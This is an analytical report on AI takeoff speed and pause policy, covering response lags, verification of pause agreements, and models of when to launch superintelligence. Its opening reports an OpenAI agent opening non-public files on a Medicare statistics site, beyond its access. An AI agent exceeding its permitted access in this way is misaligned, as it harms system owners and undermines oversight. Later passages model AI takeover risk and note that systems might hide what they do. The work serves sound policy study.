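In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, mostly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The first date is June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

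| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files | |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 5 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |

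The whole sequence took about three months, and more than half of that passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company took "way too long" to tell the government. He had a point about the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email to the agency, but a faster email would have left most of the lag in place. The FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills that IFP describes, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a similar rule had covered reports to Australia, counting from when OpenAI recorded the incident, the agency would have heard after 57 days instead of 83.

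The agency acted quickly after first reading the email on September 11, and by September 14 it was fixing and strengthening its systems. A broader response will take much longer. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it aims to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach.

The delay did no great harm, because the site held statistics and investigators have found no sign that the agent reached personal records. The same delay would have been more serious late in a fast takeoff. Even at the pace of 2026, AI systems changed noticeably during the three months the government was unaware. IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, which implies growth of about 50 percent over that period.

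Sometimes people notice a danger and choose a response, but carrying it out takes too long. IFP estimates that by the end of 2026, Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability led the US government to restrict its release. That would give the United States about four months to prepare for the new risks. One of the defences IFP recommends, a national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software, would take three years. It is still worth starting because it would protect some software along the way, but most of the protection would come after the new risks had arrived.

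### The time left to answer a secret breach

If two countries agree to pause and one secretly resumes development, the other has to respond before its rival catches up, however long the takeoff would have lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, finds that the time available to respond shrinks during the pause, even while both countries comply.

In its scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At first, about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement later has more chips to close the same gap.

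| Month of the pause in which the breach begins | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The leader has to notice the breach and restart within this time. Inspectors who needed ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the breach began in month 12, they would find it more than a month after the follower had caught up.

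Inspections are also meant to deter cheating. In the paper's example, each country values continued cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. A successful breakout is therefore worth 0.7 more than cooperation, but a country that is caught ends up in the open race, which is worth 2.2 less than a successful breakout. Cheating is no longer attractive if the chance of detection before catch-up is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

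As the time available shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to keep a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater. The window falls to 6.9 months by month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the necessary inspections outweighs what either country gains by cooperating instead of racing, so both would prefer to let the agreement lapse. A 32 percent chance also deters only a country that weighs the odds as assumed here. If one cheated anyway, it would succeed about two thirds of the time.

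These dates assume that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes a month, the agreement is workable only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the workable period by about four months, because catch-up time is falling by about a quarter of a month with each month of the pause at this stage.

The cost of inspections matters even more. If they cost half as much, the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it fails from the start. A verified commitment by both sides to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5, because safer cooperation is worth more. Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of inspections as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts. But the direction of the result is a problem for a plan like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, whose pause would last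 five years. The shrinkage comes entirely from compute growth, so a deal that also froze the number of chips would avoid it.

A slower takeoff barely helps. When Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the last workable date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The shift is small partly because he keeps the follower's catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. If whatever made the takeoff slow also slowed a cheating rival, the leader would have more time to respond.

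A government could also notice a breach in time and decide to do nothing. The example's values imply milder dangers than Gan's takeoff scenario. With the scenario's figures, an open race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. By month 10.4 the inspections cost too much, so the agreement would be workable for only about four months.

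### Whether slow change takes longer to notice

The worked example assumed that a three-month lag stays at three months when the takeoff takes twice as long. A critic of slow takeoff could object that the lag would grow, because no single step in a slow takeoff is big enough to alarm anyone. None of the models tests this objection, but Gan's path can show when it would be right.

It depends on what people react to. Suppose developers release a model every two months, and compare three possible alarms:

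| What raises the alarm | Months left, 18-month takeoff | Months left, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A visible accident six months after the start | 12 | 30 |
| Capability 0.1 higher than at the start | 12 | 24 |
| A single release that adds at least 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

If people react to accidents, and accidents happen at a fixed rate per month, people take about as long to notice the danger in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. The objection then fails, and the slower takeoff leaves much more time to respond. Accidents probably also become more likely as capability rises, in which case noticing would take longer in the slow takeoff, but less than twice as long.

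If people compare each system with a fixed starting point, doubling the length of a takeoff doubles the time they take to notice a change, but it also doubles the time they have left to respond.

The objection is correct if people compare each release only with the previous one. In the 18-month takeoff, the alarm comes at the first release that adds 0.1, which brings capability to 0.41. In the 36-month takeoff the steps are smaller, so the alarm doesn't come until capability has reached 0.60. People have four months left in both cases, but in the slower takeoff they start from a more dangerous system. Doubling the length of the takeoff then only exposes them to risk for 18 more months.

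The objection applies mainly to noticing. Suppose that in the 18-month takeoff people need one month to notice a danger and three to decide and act, so the lag is 22 percent of the takeoff. If noticing takes twice as long in the 36-month takeoff, and deciding and acting still take three months, the lag is five months, or 14 percent. Noticing would have to take five months, five times as long as in the faster takeoff, before the slower one lost its advantage. Deciding could also take longer, since a legislature that sees no emergency may put off a vote, but many of the steps in passing and enforcing a law take about the same time at any pace of AI progress.

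The events of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review that it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. A conspicuous accident thus led people to an earlier one they had missed. The pause agreement is closer to what the critic has in mind. Over 24 months, the time available to respond to a breach falls by half, while the capability gap between the two countries stays the same. Officials who checked the gap every month would miss this change, but they could detect it by tracking installed compute since the start of the pause.

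One case from one year can't show how the lag varies with the speed of progress. To find out, researchers could compare fields in which AI improves at different rates, recording when each incident happened, when someone noticed it and when a countermeasure was working. If the lag is about as many months in slow-moving fields as in fast-moving ones, a slower takeoff gives people an advantage. If the lag grows in proportion to the time capability takes to double, the advantage disappears, and if it grows faster than that, the critic is right. The incident reports that Congress is considering could supply the data if they include when each incident occurred as well as when the developer discovered it.

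A quicker approach would be an experiment in which researchers show reviewers the same rise in test results, divided into nine releases for some and 18 for others. Half of each group would see each release compared with the previous one, and the other half would see it compared with the first. If reviewers shown 18 releases raised the alarm at a higher capability than those shown nine, but only when they lacked the comparison with the first release, regulators could deal with most of the problem by requiring that comparison. The experiment couldn't reproduce the commercial pressure to ignore bad news, so the effect in a real company might be larger.

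Records of past incidents understate response lag, which favours the optimists. They contain only the incidents that someone eventually found, and those with the longest lags are the most likely to be missing. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Developers could estimate how many incidents they are missing by searching the same records again with better tools and counting the new incidents they find.

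## Which catastrophes and losses are counted

Gan's takeoff model includes only loss of control, so a developer in it has no safety reason to end an early pause while research keeps working. War, engineered pandemics and ordinary deaths can each give people a reason to end a pause at some point, and the danger of dictatorship also gives them a reason to care how the pause is run.

### Other existential risks

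Bostrom describes a minimal model by Binder (2021) in which people can launch superintelligence whenever they choose. Until they do, there is a background risk, with a hazard rate of m per year, that some other catastrophe ends civilisation. If the superintelligence is aligned, it ends all other existential risks, and if it is misaligned, humanity dies out.

If a(t) is the chance that a system launched in year t is aligned, the chance of a good outcome is

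a(t) × e^(−mt)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best launch date comes when the two effects balance:

a′(t) ÷ a(t) = m

The left side is the proportional rate of safety improvement. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 51 percent. That is a proportional gain of 2 percent, so people should wait unless the background hazard is above 2 percent a year. If a year would instead raise the chance from 99 to 99.1 percent, launching is better even when the hazard is just over 0.1 percent a year.

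For illustration, the table below assumes that launching today would carry a 50 percent risk and that research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. This reduction is equivalent to a continuous rate, r, of 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to m ÷ (m + r).

| Background hazard per year | What it might include | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
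| 0 | Nothing but loss of control | No limit | Approaches zero |
| 0.003% | Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change | 71 years | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | Those, plus engineered pandemics and other new technology | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | A much more dangerous world | 17 years | 9% |

In the third row, waiting 38 years exposes the world to a 3.7 percent chance of some other catastrophe, while the risk from AI falls from 50 to 0.9 percent. The delays are so long partly because the model assumes that AI poses no danger before the launch and that research never slows down.

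Which hazard to count also depends on whose survival matters. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch AI at a risk of 9 percent, even if humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell below 1 percent.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese uses estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* to put the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change at 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point, starting from 50 percent in 2022. That reduction is about 300 times the yearly risk from the other three dangers. If those were the only other dangers, people could delay AI for a thousand years without adding much risk.

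New technologies are more dangerous than natural hazards. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks add up to about 8 percent over a century, close to his 10 percent for AI. These risks matter most for McAleese's rule of thumb, which compares the risk from AI with the sum of all other risks. If they are growing, delaying AI looks worse. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive the other dangers, but if it came last, they would have to survive them all without its help. Hurrying, however, would leave less time for alignment research. McAleese therefore favours slowing the other dangerous technologies too, so that people can delay AI without facing those dangers unaided.

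Comparing the totals can give the wrong answer, though, because Binder's condition compares yearly changes. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent is only about 0.08 points a year, far less than the 1 point a year by which research is supposed to reduce AI risk. All 8 points would have to be concentrated in about eight years to cancel that reduction. Waiting makes sense with an AI risk of 5 percent if research lowers it by a point a year, but not with a risk of 50 percent if research has stalled.

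### Danger from technology in general

Trammell and Aschenbrenner count existential catastrophes from any human technology. If all the danger is state hazard and later technology is safer, faster growth lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. In one of their simulations, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

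Growth can also reduce risk by making people richer. Extra consumption then matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more for safety. As a result, the hazard may rise at first and fall later. According to the December 2025 version of the paper, the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high. Growth can still be too fast if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, according to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026).

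This argument concerns speeding up technology as a whole and may not apply to AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², that falls with calendar time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard increases without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

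AI development resembles this counterexample if safety knowledge takes calendar time to develop and developers can speed up capability without speeding up safety. It looks more like the main argument if stronger AI speeds up both. In the part of the paper about wealth, the economists also assume that governments respond well to danger. They say their results are not a case against regulation, since one benefit of growth in their model is that strict regulation arrives sooner.

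### War and misuse

A longer takeoff leaves more time for a war or an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon. This counts against going slowly only to the extent that stronger AI would remove those dangers. Carlsmith thinks the first years after safe superintelligence could still be quite dangerous, in which case waiting would add less risk than Binder's model implies. He also notes that biological risk may rise as AI spreads the necessary skills faster than defences improve. If so, a pause before AI has those skills is safer than a pause afterwards.

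War can also make AI more dangerous. McAleese thinks even a nuclear war would probably not end civilisation, but a conflict between great powers could destroy the cooperation needed to develop AI safely. The figure of 0.003 percent a year includes only the direct danger from war.

Slowing AI could cause a war, especially if one country enforces the slowdown by attacking another's data centres. Lifland estimates the risk of takeover at 50 percent under sabotage of China and 55 percent under American regulation, without counting war. If sabotage also carried an independent 10 percent risk of a war as bad as a takeover, the chance of avoiding both would be 45 percent, the same as under regulation alone. If the risk of war were higher than that, sabotage would be more dangerous than regulation.

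### Who ends up in control

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator that owns no AI can decide when development may continue, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. No neutral regulator oversees both the United States and China. To approve a new system, international inspectors might have to see the developer's secret methods, and each country would expect some inspectors to pass those secrets to its rival.

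Countries could avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country could use military dominance to impose the rules on everyone else. Either would put the strongest AI under the control of very few people. Limits on algorithms are even harder to enforce, because research on them doesn't need large, visible buildings. The surveillance needed to rule out secret projects could become a tool of dictatorship.

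His second worry is that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. They might regulate their own developers while their rivals carried on, or agree to a joint pause that gave a rival time to catch up. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10 percent of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer chips would be available for experiments. He thinks controls on compute could hold for at least a few years but is much less confident that they could hold for decades.

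How much these dangers matter depends on how bad permanent dictatorship would be compared with an AI takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race has a 50 percent chance of ending in takeover and a 5 percent chance of ending in dictatorship, while a slowdown run by a single central project has a 30 percent chance of each. The slowdown lowers the chance of takeover by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of dictatorship by 25. The slowdown is better only if dictatorship is less than 80 percent as bad as takeover, so two people who accept all four probabilities could still choose different policies.

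Carlsmith still wants people to be able to restrain AI development. If humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, ruling out a slowdown means accepting death in those scenarios. Racing, too, can concentrate power in a company or government that gets far ahead, and extra time would let people build better checks on that power. He also expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable for alignment research, so restraint could be worthwhile even if it later broke down.

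He wants to build the means of restraint before deciding whether to use them, and accepts that a slowdown could do more harm than good even while the risk of misalignment remains high. Building a domestic licensing system first keeps the choice open with little downside. The approach is less convincing for an international body with wide surveillance powers, because people could abuse those powers whether or not a slowdown ever happened.

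### Deaths that AI might have prevented

The ordinary deaths that keep Bostrom's recommended pauses short also matter in a simpler model in the same paper. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once with a risk x of killing everyone therefore gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

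(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97 percent. This depends heavily on ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Comparing launching now with never launching leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. When Bostrom includes that option, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent a year, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent, and r is the rate of safety progress. This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with the death of one person in place of the end of civilisation. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 percent.

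| Remaining risk removed per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, more people die during the wait than the lower risk saves. If it removes 90 percent a year, almost all of the risk is gone within two years. Progress between these extremes favours the longest waits, because research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to remove most of the risk.

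People also have different interests. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the same formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Delay also postpones any rise in living standards. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for AI-driven growth, and finds that this depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a parameter, θ. If θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much better off consumption can make anyone. At a θ of 2, for example, doubling consumption gives half the benefit of making it infinite. With such a ceiling,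 the planner accepts very little risk however fast the economy grows. If θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and faster growth can justify considerably more risk.

### People who do not exist yet

The 97 percent counts only people alive today, which is the obvious objection to it. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people in this context "a morally glaring omission". Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, whereas humanity continues after ordinary deaths.

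The choice of which catastrophes and losses to count accounts for much of the result. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 19 percent. If the aim is to save civilisation and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the best time under Binder's rule is after 38 years, when the risk is 0.9 percent.

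Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. For anyone who cares about the future, the first is far worse, because survivors of the second could rebuild.

Bostrom explains in a note introducing the paper that he kept its scope narrow so that it wouldn't grow even longer. He had originally planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk as well. He adds that anyone choosing a timeline would also have to consider other important factors. Length is a good reason to study one part of the problem first, but not a reason to think that future people don't matter. The 97 percent figure is the threshold for a gamble to lengthen the average life, and Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

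### From an arrival date to a takeoff

None of these works directly compares a slow takeoff with a fast one. Bostrom's life-expectancy model, Binder and McAleese all consider when superintelligence arrives or goes into use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the growth of technology in general, and *The Economics of p(doom)* weighs growth against extinction. Carlsmith comes closest to addressing takeoff speed, since he discusses restraint at each stage of AI development, and his concerns about power apply directly to a deliberately slowed takeoff.

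A month's pause adds a month of other deaths or catastrophes, provided the AI at the end of the takeoff would prevent them. In Gan's model, a month's pause at the Automated Coder lowers H by 0.117. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year reduces that benefit by less than 0.0001, and ordinary deaths at 2.5 percent a year reduce it by about 0.002. On Gan's inputs, a year's pause at the start is therefore worthwhile whichever of these losses people count.

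The long delays in the arrival-date models don't carry over to takeoff speed, because in those models AI poses no danger before launch. During a takeoff, people already live with systems that could do great harm. A slower takeoff also adds months at particular capability levels, while a later arrival date could come from waiting before any dangerous system exists.

Whether a slowdown of several years is worthwhile can depend on whose losses are counted. The table compares a one-year race with a six-year slowdown, first using Lifland's takeover risks for Plans D and A and then using a pair of invented, much lower risks. It assumes that both takeoffs start at the same time, that a takeover kills everyone, and that if there is no takeover, aligned AI ends ageing and other existential risks after takeoff. It also assumes a background risk to civilisation of 0.1 percent a year and an ordinary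 death rate of 2.5 percent a year for each person.

| Takeover risk, race and slowdown | Civilisation survives: race | Civilisation survives: slowdown | Average person alive today survives: race | Average person alive today survives: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 28% | 25% | 72% | 24% | 62% |
| 10% and 3% | 90% | 96% | 88% | 83% |

With Lifland's risks, the slowdown gives both civilisation and the average person alive today a much better chance of surviving. With the lower risks, it still gives civilisation a better chance, but the average person alive today is more likely to survive under the race, because the slowdown's five extra years of ordinary deaths outweigh the 7-point fall in the risk of takeover.

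## Which inputs change the verdict

Some inputs change only how much a longer takeoff helps, while others can make it harmful. In Gan's takeoff model, a month's pause lowers cumulative hazard, H, if research done during the pause removes more hazard from the rest of the takeoff than waiting adds. Scaling up every hazard raises both amounts in proportion, so it makes a helpful pause more valuable but can't make it harmful. Lowering the safety yield reduces only the hazard that research removes, so a low enough yield makes the pause harmful.

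The table covers two ways of gaining a month. The developer can pause briefly at the Automated Coder and then return to its original pace, or it can go slightly slower throughout. Most of the reversal values follow from Gan's formulas, though he doesn't report them. Every starting value is a judgment or an assumption.

| Input and its value in the scenario | Delay helps more if it is | Where an extra month starts to add risk | Evidence for the value |
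|---|---|---|---|
| Safety yield (8.3% of later hazard removed a month) | Higher | Below 2% of the fitted yield for an early pause, 24% for a slower pace | Fitted to one judgment |
| State hazard's share of the total (50%) | Lower | Nowhere, even at 100% | Assumed |
| Share of hazard in the upper half of the capability scale (75%) | Higher | Nowhere, even at 10% | Assumed |
| Full-speed risk (75%) | Higher | Nowhere, unless delay has other costs | Forecasts and surveys from 5% to 75% |
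| Full-speed takeoff length (18 months) | Longer | Below about 5.4 months for a slower pace | Forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months |
| Knowledge that carries over to stronger systems (all of it) | Higher | If half is lost with every 4% of the capability scale, for an early pause | Assumed |
| Danger after completion (none) | Higher | Nowhere; it makes late pauses less harmful | Assumed |

### How low the safety yield can go

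If safety research achieves nothing, each extra month from a slower pace adds risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that this holds whatever share of compute developers give to capability research, so even a common rule would not slow them down. The one exception is an early pause after which developers catch up.

A slower pace helps even if the yield is well below its fitted value. At the fitted value, a month gained by going slightly slower throughout lets learning remove 0.108 from H, while exposure adds 0.026. The amount learning removes is proportional to the yield, so the two effects cancel when the yield is 0.026 ÷ 0.108, or 24 percent, of its fitted value.

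For a pause, the yield needed to break even depends on when it starts:

| Pause starts in month | Yield needed, as a share of the fitted yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 6 | 4% |
| 12 | 17% |
| 14 | 35% |
| 16 | 111% |
| 17 | 321% |

Someone who thinks safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes should therefore still want a pause in month 6, but not in month 12.

Gan also compares his one-year rules under different assumptions about safety research, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The numbers are again percentage points cut from that risk, so a negative number means the rule raises it.

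| Change to the scenario | Compute minimums | Pause, with freed compute going to safety | Risk limit | Only older models may help with AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 55 | 11 | 7 |
| Yield is a quarter as high | 15 | 21 | −24 | −12 |
| Yield is half as high | 35 | 35 | −21 | −6 |
| Yield is 1.5 times as high | 68 | 66 | 60 | 20 |
| Half of knowledge carries over | 47 | 42 | −2 | 0 |
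| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 59 | 49 | −24 | 7 |
| Safety research speeds up as total compute grows | 71 | 68 | 74 | 36 |

Compute minimums and the early pause help in every row, although the benefit varies more than threefold. The risk limit is one of the worst rules in some rows and the best in another. It slows development only when the hazard is already high, so if research is weak, people spend many months at the limit without making the systems much safer.

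The risk limit also does badly if some safety research advances capability. Under this rule, the developer must keep its total pace low, so it probably has to do less of that research and takes longer to make the next step safe.

Whether a risk limit helps can also depend on how the calculation treats a low yield. Suppose the yield is half its fitted value. Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, which requires assuming that the systems themselves are less dangerous than before. The scenario's original limit of 0.0492 a month then raises the risk to about 82 percent. If the systems are as dangerous as before, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the same limit lowers it to 88.1 percent.

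Both calculations are correct, but which one applies depends on whether the forecaster had already assumed weak research when arriving at 75 percent. If so, the limit makes things worse. If the forecaster had assumed stronger research and then learns that it is weak, the 75 percent is out of date and the limit helps a little. The limit does not keep the delay within a year in either case.

### How much state hazard, and when it comes

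A larger share of state hazard weakens the case for delay, but in Gan's scenario it doesn't reverse the verdict on going slightly slower throughout. Even if all the hazard were state hazard, an extra month would add about 0.05 of exposure, less than half of what learning removes.

The state share matters more for late pauses. With the yield unchanged, a pause has to start by month 14.8 to help, rather than month 15.9, if all the hazard is state hazard. If none of it is, a pause helps at any point before completion.

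Where the hazard falls on the capability scale has a similar effect. The last useful date is month 14.9 if half of the hazard comes in the upper half of the scale, and month 16.4 if 90 percent does. Even if the first systems were so dangerous that 90 percent of the hazard came in the lower half, a month's pause at the start would lower H by about 0.08, compared with 0.117 in the scenario, because most of that hazard would still lie ahead when the Automated Coder arrived.

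These dates may make the inputs look less important than they are. A pause in month 15 helps under some of these assumptions and hurts under others. An official deciding then would need to know both the state share and where the hazard falls, and nobody has measured either.

### Lower full-speed risks

Gan cites several figures below the scenario's 75 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should probably be somewhat lower than one that is.

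Scaling down every hazard doesn't change the last useful date for a pause, but it does make each month of delay reduce risk by less. When *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reruns the race at a full-speed risk of 25 percent, going slightly slower removes 0.017 from H per month instead of 0.083. A common rule with no limit on delay cuts the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original scenario.

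A lower risk can reverse the verdict if delay also does a fixed amount of harm. If aligned AI would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, a month's pause lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 0.002. If the full-speed risk is below about 2.4 percent, that loss is larger than the benefit of pausing for even an early month. At 5 percent, a full year's pause at the Automated Coder is still worthwhile on Gan's yield, since it lowers H by 0.032 while ordinary deaths lower survival by 0.025. At half that yield, the pause would not be worthwhile, because H would fall by only about 0.02.

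Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent needs to know the yield much more precisely than someone who puts it at 75 percent.

### How long takeoff takes

Gan cites the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. These forecasts are judgments built into a forecasting model.

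A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger into less time, so each month of exposure adds more risk. For each month gained by going slightly slower in a 9-month takeoff, learning removes 0.110, about the same as in an 18-month takeoff, but exposure adds 0.064 instead of 0.026. The net benefit falls to 0.046, and it reaches zero when a full-speed takeoff lasts about 5.4 months. A forecaster whose median is 9 months probably gives some weight to takeoffs that short.

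Gan also reruns his scenario with a 36-month takeoff. The table shows how the main risk comparisons change, in percentage points relative to the full-speed risk of 75 percent.

| Case | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums, research achieves nothing | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Only older models help, research achieves nothing | +16.8 | +14.5 |
| 12-month pause at the start, research achieves nothing | −4.7 | −2.3 |
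| Risk limit, yield half as high | +6.6 | −0.3 |

The risk limit is the only input whose effect changes sign, and that effect is close to zero in the longer takeoff. If research achieves nothing, the last date at which a 12-month pause lowers risk moves from month 12.8 to month 30.

The rerun is a weaker test than it looks because Gan refits the yield to the same 40 percent judgment for each takeoff length, which guarantees that an early pause works in the longer takeoff too. It tests whether other rules still work, assuming an early pause does, but not whether safety research would be as productive in a slow takeoff as in a fast one.

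### Where the racing model stops fitting

Some limits in Gan's appendices mark where he can't fit the race, not where the verdict reverses. Beyond these limits, no value for how decisive a lead is makes three developers choose the assumed 50 percent research share. The fit fails if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, state hazard is more than about 0.79 of the total, the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, or a year's pause at the start would leave a risk above about 49 percent.

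In the 9-month takeoff, a month of delay still lowers risk, but its value is highest when developers spend 16 percent of their compute on capability research, and it falls as they spend more. For a developer at 50 percent, each further increase in speed adds less hazard per month saved than the last. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the developer would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible, so 50 percent can't be a stable choice.

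If Gan instead keeps the scenario's value for how decisive a lead is, developers in the 9-month case put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. They finish in 7 months, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Slowing down would still reduce risk, but the race gives developers even less reason to do it.

The limit on full-speed risk has a different cause. When that risk is 10 percent, slowing down slightly lowers H by 0.0063 per month of delay. Three developers would accept a month's delay only if it lowered H by at least 0.0075, even with no prize to compete for. They would therefore race faster than the scenario assumes, although slowing down would make everyone safer.

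The 13-month limit lies within the range of median forecasts, so the scenario's race results should be recalculated before they are applied to a 9- or 12-month takeoff.

### Knowledge that stops working

Early rules still help a good deal if half of what researchers learn becomes outdated over the whole capability scale. According to Gan's formulas, an early pause would add risk only if knowledge became outdated much faster, losing half its value with every 4 percent of the scale. Developers at full speed cover the first 4 percent in about three months. At that rate of loss, research done at the Automated Coder would be almost useless by the time AI reached the halfway point.

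Methods developed in the lower half of the scale might also work perfectly there and not at all in the upper half, perhaps because systems become able to hide what they are doing. A 12-month pause at the start would then reduce only the hazard that comes before the halfway point, which is a quarter of the total. It would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 69 percent, rather than to 40 percent.

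This puts numbers on Yudkowsky's objection to practising on weaker systems. He may be right that the lessons would fail when people most needed them. If so, a short early pause is a poor substitute for research that works on the later systems, though it isn't necessarily harmful.

Danger after the takeoff, by contrast, makes late delay more useful. If a quarter of the full-speed hazard comes after the takeoff, the risk limit lowers the total risk by 20 points instead of 11, and the rule about older models lowers it by 12 instead of 7. The effect of early rules changes little, so people who disagree about what happens after top-expert-dominating AI arrives can still agree about how to handle the start of the takeoff.

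### Promising a risk limit and a deadline together

A government might want to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a limit and that no capability level will arrive more than a year late, about the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to keep both promises. He measures productivity relative to the fitted yield, so 1 means research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

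He finds a minimum in four steps:

1. Just before completion, the strongest system has a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any protection. The limit is 0.0492, which is about 57 times lower. Safety knowledge, S, must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05.
2. Researchers learn fastest if they have all the compute. At the fitted yield, they then add 0.0861 × 2.74, or about 0.236, to S each month.
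3. Reaching 4.05 at that speed takes 4.05 ÷ 0.236, or 17.2 months.
4. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are at most 30 months to learn. Productivity must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57.

Below 0.57, no rule can satisfy both promises. Reaching 0.57 isn't enough, because the calculation gives all the compute to safety research for 30 months, which would leave developers none to build stronger systems. It also leaves out step hazard.

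Gan then finds a policy that works from 0.69. Developers spend all their compute on safety research for the first year, while capability stays at the Automated Coder. They then follow the original full-speed path a year late. Their stock of compute is larger by then, so this path takes only 12.5 percent of it, and the rest can go to safety research.

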